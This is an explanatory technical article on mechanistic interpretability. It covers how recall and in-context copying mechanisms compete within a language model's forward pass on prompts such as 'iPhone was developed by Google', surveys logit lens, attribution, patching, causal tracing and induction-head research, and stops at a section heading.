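# Rival answers inside a language model: how competing mechanisms settle one prediction, and whether the loser counts as a belief

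## What does it mean for one forward pass to hold rival answers?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Some texts give the model grounds for two continuations that cannot both be right. An example is the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". What the model learned in training favours "Apple", but the prompt favours "Google" because the same sentence appears earlier with that ending.

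Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built a test set of 10,000 prompts on this pattern and tracked the scores of the two words through the network. In their account, a mechanism that recalls the fact competes with one that copies from the prompt, and the winning mechanism determines the prediction. The competition takes place within one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from the prompt to the probabilities for the next token. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's output by what its individual parts compute.

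### The parts, and the sum they produce

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which share one basic design. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the model used in much of this research, the vector has 768 numbers. Every later part of the network adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running total is called the residual stream.

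The additions come from a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, with 12 attention heads in each attention block. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, reads the vectors there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only heads move information between words, so information about "Google" in the first sentence can reach the blank at the end only through them. The MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers think MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

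Ortu and colleagues write the update at layer $l$ as

$$x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $a^l$ the output of the attention block and $m^l$ the output of the MLP layer. The attention block takes $x^{l-1}$ as its input and the MLP layer takes $x^{l-1} + a^l$. Nothing ever overwrites the stream; a part that "removes" information does so by adding its negative. Applying the rule from the first layer to the last, $L$, gives

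$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l)$$

At the end, the network compares the vector at the last position with a stored direction for each token in the vocabulary. These directions make up the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, and the comparison gives each token a raw score called a logit. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of "Apple" is also a sum. In GPT-2 small it has 157 terms, apart from some constant offsets: one for each of the 144 attention heads, one for each of the 12 MLP layers, and one for the starting vector.

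Before the comparison, the network normalises the final vector, mainly by dividing it by its own standard deviation. That divisor depends on all the components together, so no component's contribution is strictly its own. Researchers usually hold the divisor at the value it took in the actual run, which makes the sum exact. This is what the common phrase "up to normalisation" means when researchers say that logits add up across components. The sum includes only direct contributions. If a head in layer 3 matters mostly because a head in layer 9 uses its output, that influence is counted as part of the layer 9 head's contribution.

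### From scores to probabilities

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that token $i$ with logit $z_i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose "Apple" has a logit of 15 and "Google" one of 14. (Ortu and colleagues measured final logits of roughly this size in GPT-2 small.) The ratio of their probabilities is $e^{15-14} = e \approx 2.72$. If the other tokens have negligible probability, "Apple" has a probability of $2.72 / 3.72$, about 73%, and "Google" has about 27%. If other tokens take 20% in total, the two drop to about 58% and 22%, but their ratio stays the same. The ratio depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 3 and 2 would give the same ratio. This difference is the log-odds of the two tokens.

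Log-odds are the natural unit for measuring which answer each component pushes the prediction toward. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas its effect on the probability depends on what the other components contribute. A component that adds 2 to a token's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 98% to only 99.7%. Measured in probability, the effect looks large in the first case and negligible in the second, though the component contributes the same amount to the log-odds in both.

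The sum also doesn't show which contributions produced it. A final log-odds of 1 in favour of "Apple" over "Google" can arise because a single head added 1 and everything else was neutral, or because some heads added 6 for "Apple" and others added 5 for "Google". Both computations split the probability between the two answers 73 to 27, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell the computations apart. Whether such a split expresses a degree of belief is a separate question.

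### Reading the intermediate states

The simplest way to look inside the model is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, giving the logits the network would produce if it stopped there. Repeating this at every layer shows how the logits for "Apple" and "Google" rise.

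The trace has known defects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails to give plausible predictions on several other open models, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. For BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. The lens is also biased. Averaged over a dataset, it gives some words systematically more probability than the final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the open Pythia family differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

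This happens because early and middle layers do not encode information in the format that the output step expects. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for this with a learned translation. At each layer $\ell$, it multiplies the vector $h_\ell$ by a matrix $A_\ell$, adds a constant vector $b_\ell$, and then applies the logit lens. They train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output, without changing the model. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and with much less bias. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that, in the transformer it examines, mid-layer decoding accuracy rises from 0.05–0.08 with the raw lens to 0.30–0.36 with a learned one.

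A better lens reveals mostly guesswork in the early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top-ranked tokens came from the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus (words like determiners and prepositions), compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced roughly 80% of those early picks. It is therefore normal for an early layer to rank another word above the eventual answer, and this is poor evidence for a rival.

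Even the best lens reading is also correlational. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that the method reveals what an activation contains, which may differ from what the model later uses. When Belrose and colleagues deleted the residual stream directions that most influenced the tuned lens's readings, the model's own output tended to suffer disproportionately too. This suggests that the tuned lens generally relies on features the model also uses, but it doesn't establish that the model uses what the lens reads in a particular case, such as "Apple" at layer 8.

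### Assigning credit to components

Logit attribution applies the same projection to the output of a single component instead of the whole stream. If a head's output is $c$ and $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding matrix, the head's score is $(u_{\text{Google}} - u_{\text{Apple}}) \cdot c$. The head pushes towards "Google" if the score is positive and towards "Apple" if it is negative. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used this method on prompts that state "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. They scored all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b by whether each favoured "Warsaw" or "London", and looked for heads that pushed the same way across batches of prompts.

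*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the error that attribution scores incur by holding the normalisation fixed. For each head in GPT-2 small, it compared the attribution score with the true direct effect, calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final vector, normalising again and measuring the change in the correct token's logit. The two differed on average by about 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of GPT-2 small retrained to run without this normalisation, the gap was zero. However, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeats its lens analysis with a method that accounts for normalisation and gets results that differ only in magnitude. Attribution can therefore be used to find which components matter and which answer they favour, but the exact amounts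 are less reliable.

Rivals are also hard to identify because some components erase other components' output, and on a chart of attribution scores this looks just like competition over the answer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a small four-layer transformer and found that six of the eight heads in the third layer removed about 90% of the output of one first-layer head. Attribution gives the first-layer head a large score and the erasing heads large scores of the opposite sign. One test prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". That credit stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text instead, so it cannot have reflected anything the head computed from the prompt.

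### Interfering with the computation

To show that a component matters, researchers change it and watch the model's output. One such change is ablation, which removes the component's output. A crude version replaces that output with zeros, an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another prompt. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep what the prompts have in common. For the iPhone prompt, averaging over many prompts about companies would remove *which* company a head had read but keep the information that the answer is a company, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests.

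Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate activation patching with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved value, and check whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the output suggests that the component handles that difference.

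Inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which components the behaviour needs, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are enough to restore it. If either of two heads can produce the answer without the other, disabling one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who runs only that test will conclude that the head does not matter. In real models, some heads take over when others are disabled, so ablating a head may have little effect even if it normally contributes a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

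Researchers can also make the opposite error and attribute a behaviour to a pathway that played no role in the original run. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) recounts Makelov and colleagues' finding that patching part of a vector can change a model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Scaling multiplies a head's output or one of its attention weights by a factor $\alpha$. Ortu and colleagues scaled the weight with which the last position attends to the word "Google" in a given head. They did this after the network had computed the attention weights, so the head's other weights did not change. A factor of 0 switches the connection off, and a factor of 5 makes it five times as strong. Yu and colleagues scaled the output of whole heads and also tried negative factors, which reverse the direction of the head's contribution. Some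 papers call all of these interventions ablation, even when the factor is above one and the head is amplified. Scaling is a good test of whether a head can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what the head does in an ordinary run, since the network never runs a head at five times its normal strength on its own.

### When two answers count as rivals

These tools let us state the claim about the iPhone prompt precisely. A forward pass holds rival answers when two tokens are incompatible answers to the same question, some components favour one token while others favour the other, and interfering with one group of components shifts the output towards the other group's token.

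The condition about components is easy to meet on its own. With 157 terms in the sum, almost any two tokens will have some terms on each side. The intervention is needed to show that the opposing terms are large, that they decide the outcome, and that they are not just a head and a component that erases its output. The iPhone and Warsaw cases pass this test, at least in the models where the experiments worked. Scaling one or a few heads switched many answers from the false city to the true one or the reverse, though the results varied a good deal between models and prompts.

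An intervention can produce this result just by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference improves whenever the wrong answer gets worse, so a patch that pulls all the model's predictions towards uniform will improve it. If damaging a head makes "Google" much less likely, the researcher still has to check that "Apple" became more likely and that the model did not start producing something unrelated.

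Several other situations produce more than one answer without producing rivals in this sense:

- **Several acceptable continuations.** After "iPhone was developed by", the tokens "Apple", "the" and "Steve" could each begin a true sentence. A model that divides its probability among them is uncertain about wording. One pathway may well support all of them at once.
- **Different answers across samples.** Chat systems usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question may get "Apple" in one reply and "Google" in the next. The variation comes from the draw. The forward pass gives the same probabilities each time, and a 73 to 27 split varies in the same way whether two pathways produced it or one.
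- **Different answers to reworded questions.** Here there are two prompts and two forward passes. Each may run without any internal opposition and still end in a different place. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, replaced the second iPhone sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone?" and got noticeably different results from the same models. Their comparison says something about what strengthens copying, and the contest within each run still needs its own measurement.

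Multiple-choice questions are a harder case. Gupta and colleagues found that their models moved the valid options (A, B, C and D, say) to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers, and chose among them in the second half. To check this without the tuned lens, they saved activations while the model judged whether a review was positive or negative, and inserted them into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the activations were inserted early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted late. So the middle of the network does hold four candidate answers at once. But the finding concerns layers, and it does not show that separate components promote separate letters. We won't know whether they do until someone splits the sum of the components' outputs and intervenes on its parts.

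### Where the disagreement comes from

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) sorts conflicts into three categories by where the competing answers come from, and later work has largely adopted these categories.

In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, as the iPhone and Warsaw prompts do. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause, so the prompt can be true, as when a recent document names a new head of government and the training data named the old one.

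In a conflict of prompt against prompt (inter-context conflict), two passages in the same input disagree, such as an outdated web page and a current one. Software agents make this more common because they keep notes from earlier sessions in a store that engineers also call "memory", and those notes reach the model as text in the prompt. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts a clash between an agent's stored memory and its written task instructions as this kind of conflict. The same applies whenever "memory" means text that the system looks up.

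An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within what the model learned, which usually arises because its training data contained both versions. Researchers detect it by asking the same question in different words and getting different answers. That test compares separate forward passes, so it cannot show that two answers compete within one of them. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that very few studies have examined intra-memory conflict, and that experimenters cannot control one side of it by editing the prompt, as they can in the iPhone design. One of those studies, by Marjanovic and colleagues, found that language models are more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones. Two competing stored answers would produce that uncertainty, but so would a single weakly learned answer.

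## How does a model recall a fact, and how does it copy one from the prompt?

In the iPhone prompt, the model has to recall "Apple" from its weights, but it only has to copy "Google" from the text. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately.

Researchers who study recall divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the attribute is "Apple". The vector at the last position, "by", starts out with no information about Beats Music, so the model has to find what its weights associate with the subject and then move the relevant part to that position.

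### How an MLP layer can store an association

An MLP layer multiplies its input vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write this as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^\top) \cdot V$$

and interpret it as a memory. Each row of $K$ is a key, and the matching row of $V$ is its value. Multiplying the input by a key gives a coefficient, which is large when the input fits the pattern that the key detects. The function $f$ sets negative coefficients to zero, and the layer outputs the sum of the values, each weighted by its coefficient. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an imagined example in which the first matrix combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one feature for the bridge, and the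 second adds facts about it.

To see what real keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key they collected the 25 training passages with the highest coefficients and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the last layer, for example, responded to passages about TV shows.

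The values were harder to interpret. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of words and checked whether its top word matched the word that came after the passage that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers, the words matched for up to 3.5% of keys. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but a single key and value still rarely hold a complete prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it. Even one MLP layer produces its output by adding up many small contributions.

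### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places in the network that matter most for recalling a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so the model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong. The third run keeps the noise but restores one saved vector, at one position and one layer. Write $P$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ for the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ for the run with vector $h$ restored. Then

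$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The experiment used 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 regained 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of single components at that position regained up to 6.6 points for the MLP layers and only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

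A restored vector might help because it already contains the fact, or because later layers use it to look the fact up. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored early vectors while holding the MLP outputs at the same position to their corrupted values. The vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but they kept it when attention outputs were held fixed instead. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also edited the weights of a single MLP layer to link the Space Needle with Paris. Such edits carried over to reworded prompts and left other facts mostly intact.

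Changing a fact by editing certain weights is weak evidence that those weights store it. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing weights elsewhere could alter a fact just as well as editing them where tracing had located it. The tracing result may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that GPT-family models fit the original account, but that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token. The paper also argues that the original method does not suppress attention's influence enough. The claim that MLP layers store facts is therefore best supported for GPT-style models.

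### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) started from the conflict between editing and tracing and asked how the fact travels through the network. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. Their account has three stages, which the Beats Music prompt illustrates.

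The model first collects information about the subject at the last token of its name, here "Music", because only that subject position can draw on the whole name. The researchers applied the logit lens there and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Because "Music" comes before "is owned by", the model gathers attributes of Beats Music before it processes the words that specify which one to recall.

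Next, the last position takes in the relation. The researchers tested this with attention knockout, which blocks the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a window of several layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. In the example, this is when the vector at "by" comes to represent a question about ownership.

In later layers, attention heads extract the attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention sublayer, taken alone, ranked the eventual answer first, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. The answer's average rank in the subject's vector at extraction was about 1,000, so the heads do more than copy the top-ranked token.

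The heads themselves may also store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer. This test is approximate because it applies the weights to the raw token vectors, not to the enriched ones the head receives.

Later work keeps the outline of this account but suggests that the layers involved vary from fact to fact. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes much the same sequence of steps. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a given fact. These sets are often sparse and have gaps, and a layer that one fact skips may be needed for another. Building up the subject's vector still takes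 several necessary steps, but most layers are dispensable for any particular fact. An average over a thousand facts, like the one from causal tracing, can therefore show a broad band of important layers even if each fact uses only a few of them.

### Recall is itself a sum of pathways

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the heads at the end are less selective in Pythia-2.8b than the three-stage account might suggest, and do not pick out the right attribute alone. Using 106 prompts about ten relations, they split each head's logit attribution by the tokens it read from. For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", this separates what a head contributes by reading "Colosseum" from what it contributes by reading "is in the country of".

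They found four kinds of component. Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and they promote things associated with the subject regardless of the relation. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many answers of the right type, such as countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position also promote many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

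A simplified example shows how two groups of heads can together single out an answer that neither group can single out alone. Suppose the subject heads add 4 to the logits of "Italy", "Rome" and "ancient", and the relation heads add 4 to "Italy", "Spain" and "Egypt". Either group alone leaves a three-way tie, so "Italy" gets at most 33%. Together they add 8 to "Italy" and 4 to each of the other four words. Because $e^4$ is about 55, "Italy" is 55 times as probable as each of the others and has about 93% of the probability among the five.

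In Pythia-2.8b, one mixed head in layer 23 adds almost the same amount to "Italy" (0.960) and "Italian" (0.954) from the subject's tokens. The relation's tokens widen the gap by adding 0.304 to "Italy" but only 0.232 to "Italian".

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the answer's score. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. For the country prompts, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, which is equivalent to a typical answer's probability falling from 60% to under 2%. They report that removing any of the groups does significant harm, but removing the subject heads raised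 the loss on the sports prompts by only 17%, and removing the relation heads raised the loss on prompts about nutrients by 11%.

The account also changes with model size. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Information about the subject had therefore reached the word "sport" before the head attended to it. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits than those they describe.

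On the Colosseum prompt, the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. A wrong country can rank that high because the relation heads and MLP layers promote countries in general, so Albania's rank is not evidence that any part of the model places the Colosseum there.

### The copying circuit

Copying has a simpler explanation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first gave it for models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an attention head called an induction head raises the probability of B. The induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer.

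An attention weight depends on how well a vector computed at the current position (the query) matches a vector computed at the earlier position (the key, unrelated to the keys of an MLP layer). In the iPhone prompt, the final "by" has to match the earlier "Google", but at the start the vector at "Google" contains nothing about "by". The circuit solves this in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and adds information about that token. The vector at "Google" now records that "by" came before it.
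2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "by" has a query that matches positions recorded as following "by". It attends to "Google" and adds to the logit of "Google".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) confirms the two-layer requirement in a small trained model, and finds MLP layers neither necessary nor useful for the task it studies. Step 2 also has two separable parts, attending to the right place and then writing the token found there. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to trace induction heads to the training examples that produce them. A score for the attention pattern alone worked less well than a measure of the whole head, so the attention pattern does not fully capture what these heads do.

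*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current or recent tokens last time, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the test requires a general rule: if B followed A earlier, predict B when A appears again. The rule doesn't depend on whether the earlier text was true, so "Google" gets the same kind of boost as "Apple" would if the first sentence had been correct.

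A repeated sentence frame triggers these heads strongly because it makes clear which earlier passage to copy from. A single word often doesn't make this clear. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that words like "the" or "New" can have many different successors within one text. In the iPhone prompt, all the tokens of "iPhone was developed by" match the same earlier stretch of text, and only one word followed it. Turning the second sentence into a question removes this verbatim match, which may be part of the reason Dotsinski and colleagues got different results with that wording.

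Olsson and colleagues also show that copying can cause errors in ordinary text. They compared a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the model's induction heads formed. Afterwards the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which the passage repeats, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley" and the model predicted "Dursley" again.

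### How strong the evidence for induction heads is

Induction heads form abruptly, early in training. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and one-layer models developed neither the heads nor the advantage. Some other change could have caused both, so the researchers altered the architecture. They let each head's key mix information from the current token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed the same advantage. In small models, removing induction heads at test time also greatly reduced the advantage. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

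Tests on newer open models support a causal role for induction heads, but copying in these models involves more heads than the two-head circuit. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure*, removing all induction heads left models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters at chance on repeated synthetic sequences, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, and these models copy less accurately as the distance to the earlier occurrence grows.

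MLP layers may also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models and found that the head contributes to copying. Removing the MLP layer next to it did as much damage or more. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP layer. Removing a whole MLP layer is a much blunter intervention than removing one head, so this comparison doesn't show that the MLP layer does the copying.

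Models can also copy in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. These heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and are also responsible for tasks such as translating a word. Token-level heads are vital for text with no meaning, such as strings of nonsense tokens. When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. If an experimenter switches off only the token-level heads, a false statement in the prompt may therefore still influence the answer through the concept-level heads.

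Studies of recall have mostly kept copying out of their experiments, and vice versa. Chughtai and colleagues avoided prompts like "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of", because a model can answer them by copying from the subject's name. The random sequences used to define induction heads contain no facts to recall. This is a good way to identify each mechanism, but it can't show how much each contributes when a prompt triggers both, so Ortu and colleagues used prompts that set the two against each other.

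## Where is the contest between a remembered fact and a false prompt decided?

Two research groups independently built prompts that trigger recall and copying at once. Yu and colleagues presented their work in December 2023, while Ortu and colleagues were finishing a project they published in 2024. Yu's group measured how often each answer wins, then tried to change the winner by scaling a single attention head. Ortu's group followed both answers through the layers to find where one becomes stronger than the other. Their models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

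### Capital cities that contradict the training data

Yu and colleagues took 248 countries and territories, added six alternative names, and paired each with the capitals of the others to get 62,992 prompts. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They checked which city the model's full reply contained, counting "London" as the in-context answer and "Warsaw" as the memorised one. Neither is strictly a mistake, because the prompt doesn't indicate whether its first sentence is an error to ignore or a premise to accept.

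Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised capital on 43% of the prompts and the in-context city on 26%. In most of the remaining replies it just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". (The paper also states that models gave one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, which does not fit these figures.)

### Training frequency and model size

The Pythia models suit this kind of study because their training text, a collection of 210 million documents called the Pile, is public. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appears in it, and how many documents mention a country together with its capital. They then sorted the prompts into ten equal groups by frequency and compared the answers.

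The model gave a country's real capital more often when the country appeared more often in the Pile. The researchers expected this, since a model should store more about countries that are more common in its training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise finds that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it.

Models were also less likely to repeat a frequently mentioned false city, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. This is harder to explain, because copying should work equally well for either. A famous city may have a strong stored link to its own country, so "The capital of Poland is Beijing" would clash with what the model learned about China as well as about Poland. The experiment does not test this explanation. It also measures only correlations, and countries that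 appear often in the Pile differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

Yu and colleagues tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that larger ones gave the memorised answer more often. The increase appeared first for the most frequent countries, and for rarer ones only in larger models.

Both effects hold less firmly in newer models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Most of these models' training data is not public, so the researchers estimated each country's frequency from a general word count over web, Wikipedia and news text. They looked for a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between a country's frequency and its share of memorised answers, and a gap in that share of at least five percentage points between the most and least frequent tenths of countries.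 Only 17 models met both conditions. In Qwen3-32B, the largest tested, the correlation was about zero.

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. A model trained on far more text may store even rare countries so well that frequency stops making a difference, in which case the frequency effect is a sign of weakly learned facts. Alternatively, the word count may be a poor guide to what Qwen3 saw in training. The size effect held on average, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between parameter count and memorised answers on the capitals task, but the correlation was only 0.14 within the instruction-trained Qwen3 models.

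They also asked the models for the same facts without a false statement in the prompt. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the capitals, so in those models the false city usually competed with a remembered one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled no book authors at all, so when one of them repeats a false author from the prompt, no remembered author is competing with it.

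### Changing the answer with one head

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues drew 200 prompts from across the frequency groups. Pythia-1.4b had given the memorised answer on half of them and the in-context answer on the other half. The researchers used logit attribution to pick candidate heads, then kept the ones whose scaling changed the most answers in the intended direction. They identified a "memory head", head 7 in layer 15 (written 15.7), and an "in-context head", 19.14.

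Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 had the largest effect. On the full dataset, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2% (the paper's abstract gives the best result as 88%), and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. The change also removed the frequency effect. Before it, the model gave the false city less often for well-known countries, and afterwards the rates were flat across all ten groups.

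A negative factor does more than switch the head off. If a head adds $c$ to the log-odds of "Warsaw" over "London", scaling it by $\alpha$ changes the log-odds by

$$(\alpha - 1)\,c$$

as far as its direct contribution goes. Suppose $c$ is 2. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would remove those 2 points, but setting it to −0.7 makes the head contribute 1.4 in favour of "London", a total shift of 3.4. That multiplies the odds of "London" against "Warsaw" by about 30. The 86% figure therefore measures how far an experimenter can push the model with this head, which is more than the head's ordinary share in the contest.

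Scaling the head also changed how the replies began. Before the intervention, 7,961 replies opened with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, more than 90% of the total, and 92% of those went on to give the in-context city. This opening repeats the false statement word for word, a condition that triggers induction heads. Part of the effect may therefore come from starting a sentence that the model completes by copying, and only part from weakening "Warsaw" when the city is predicted. Yu and colleagues suspected that turning the head down makes the model rely more on the prompt, but they did not test this. The opening doesn't favour copying in every model. When Fouilhé and colleagues ended the prompt with the same words instead of a question, memorised answers from the instruction-trained Qwen3-14B rose from 0% to 71%.

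### Why it was harder to restore the memorised answer

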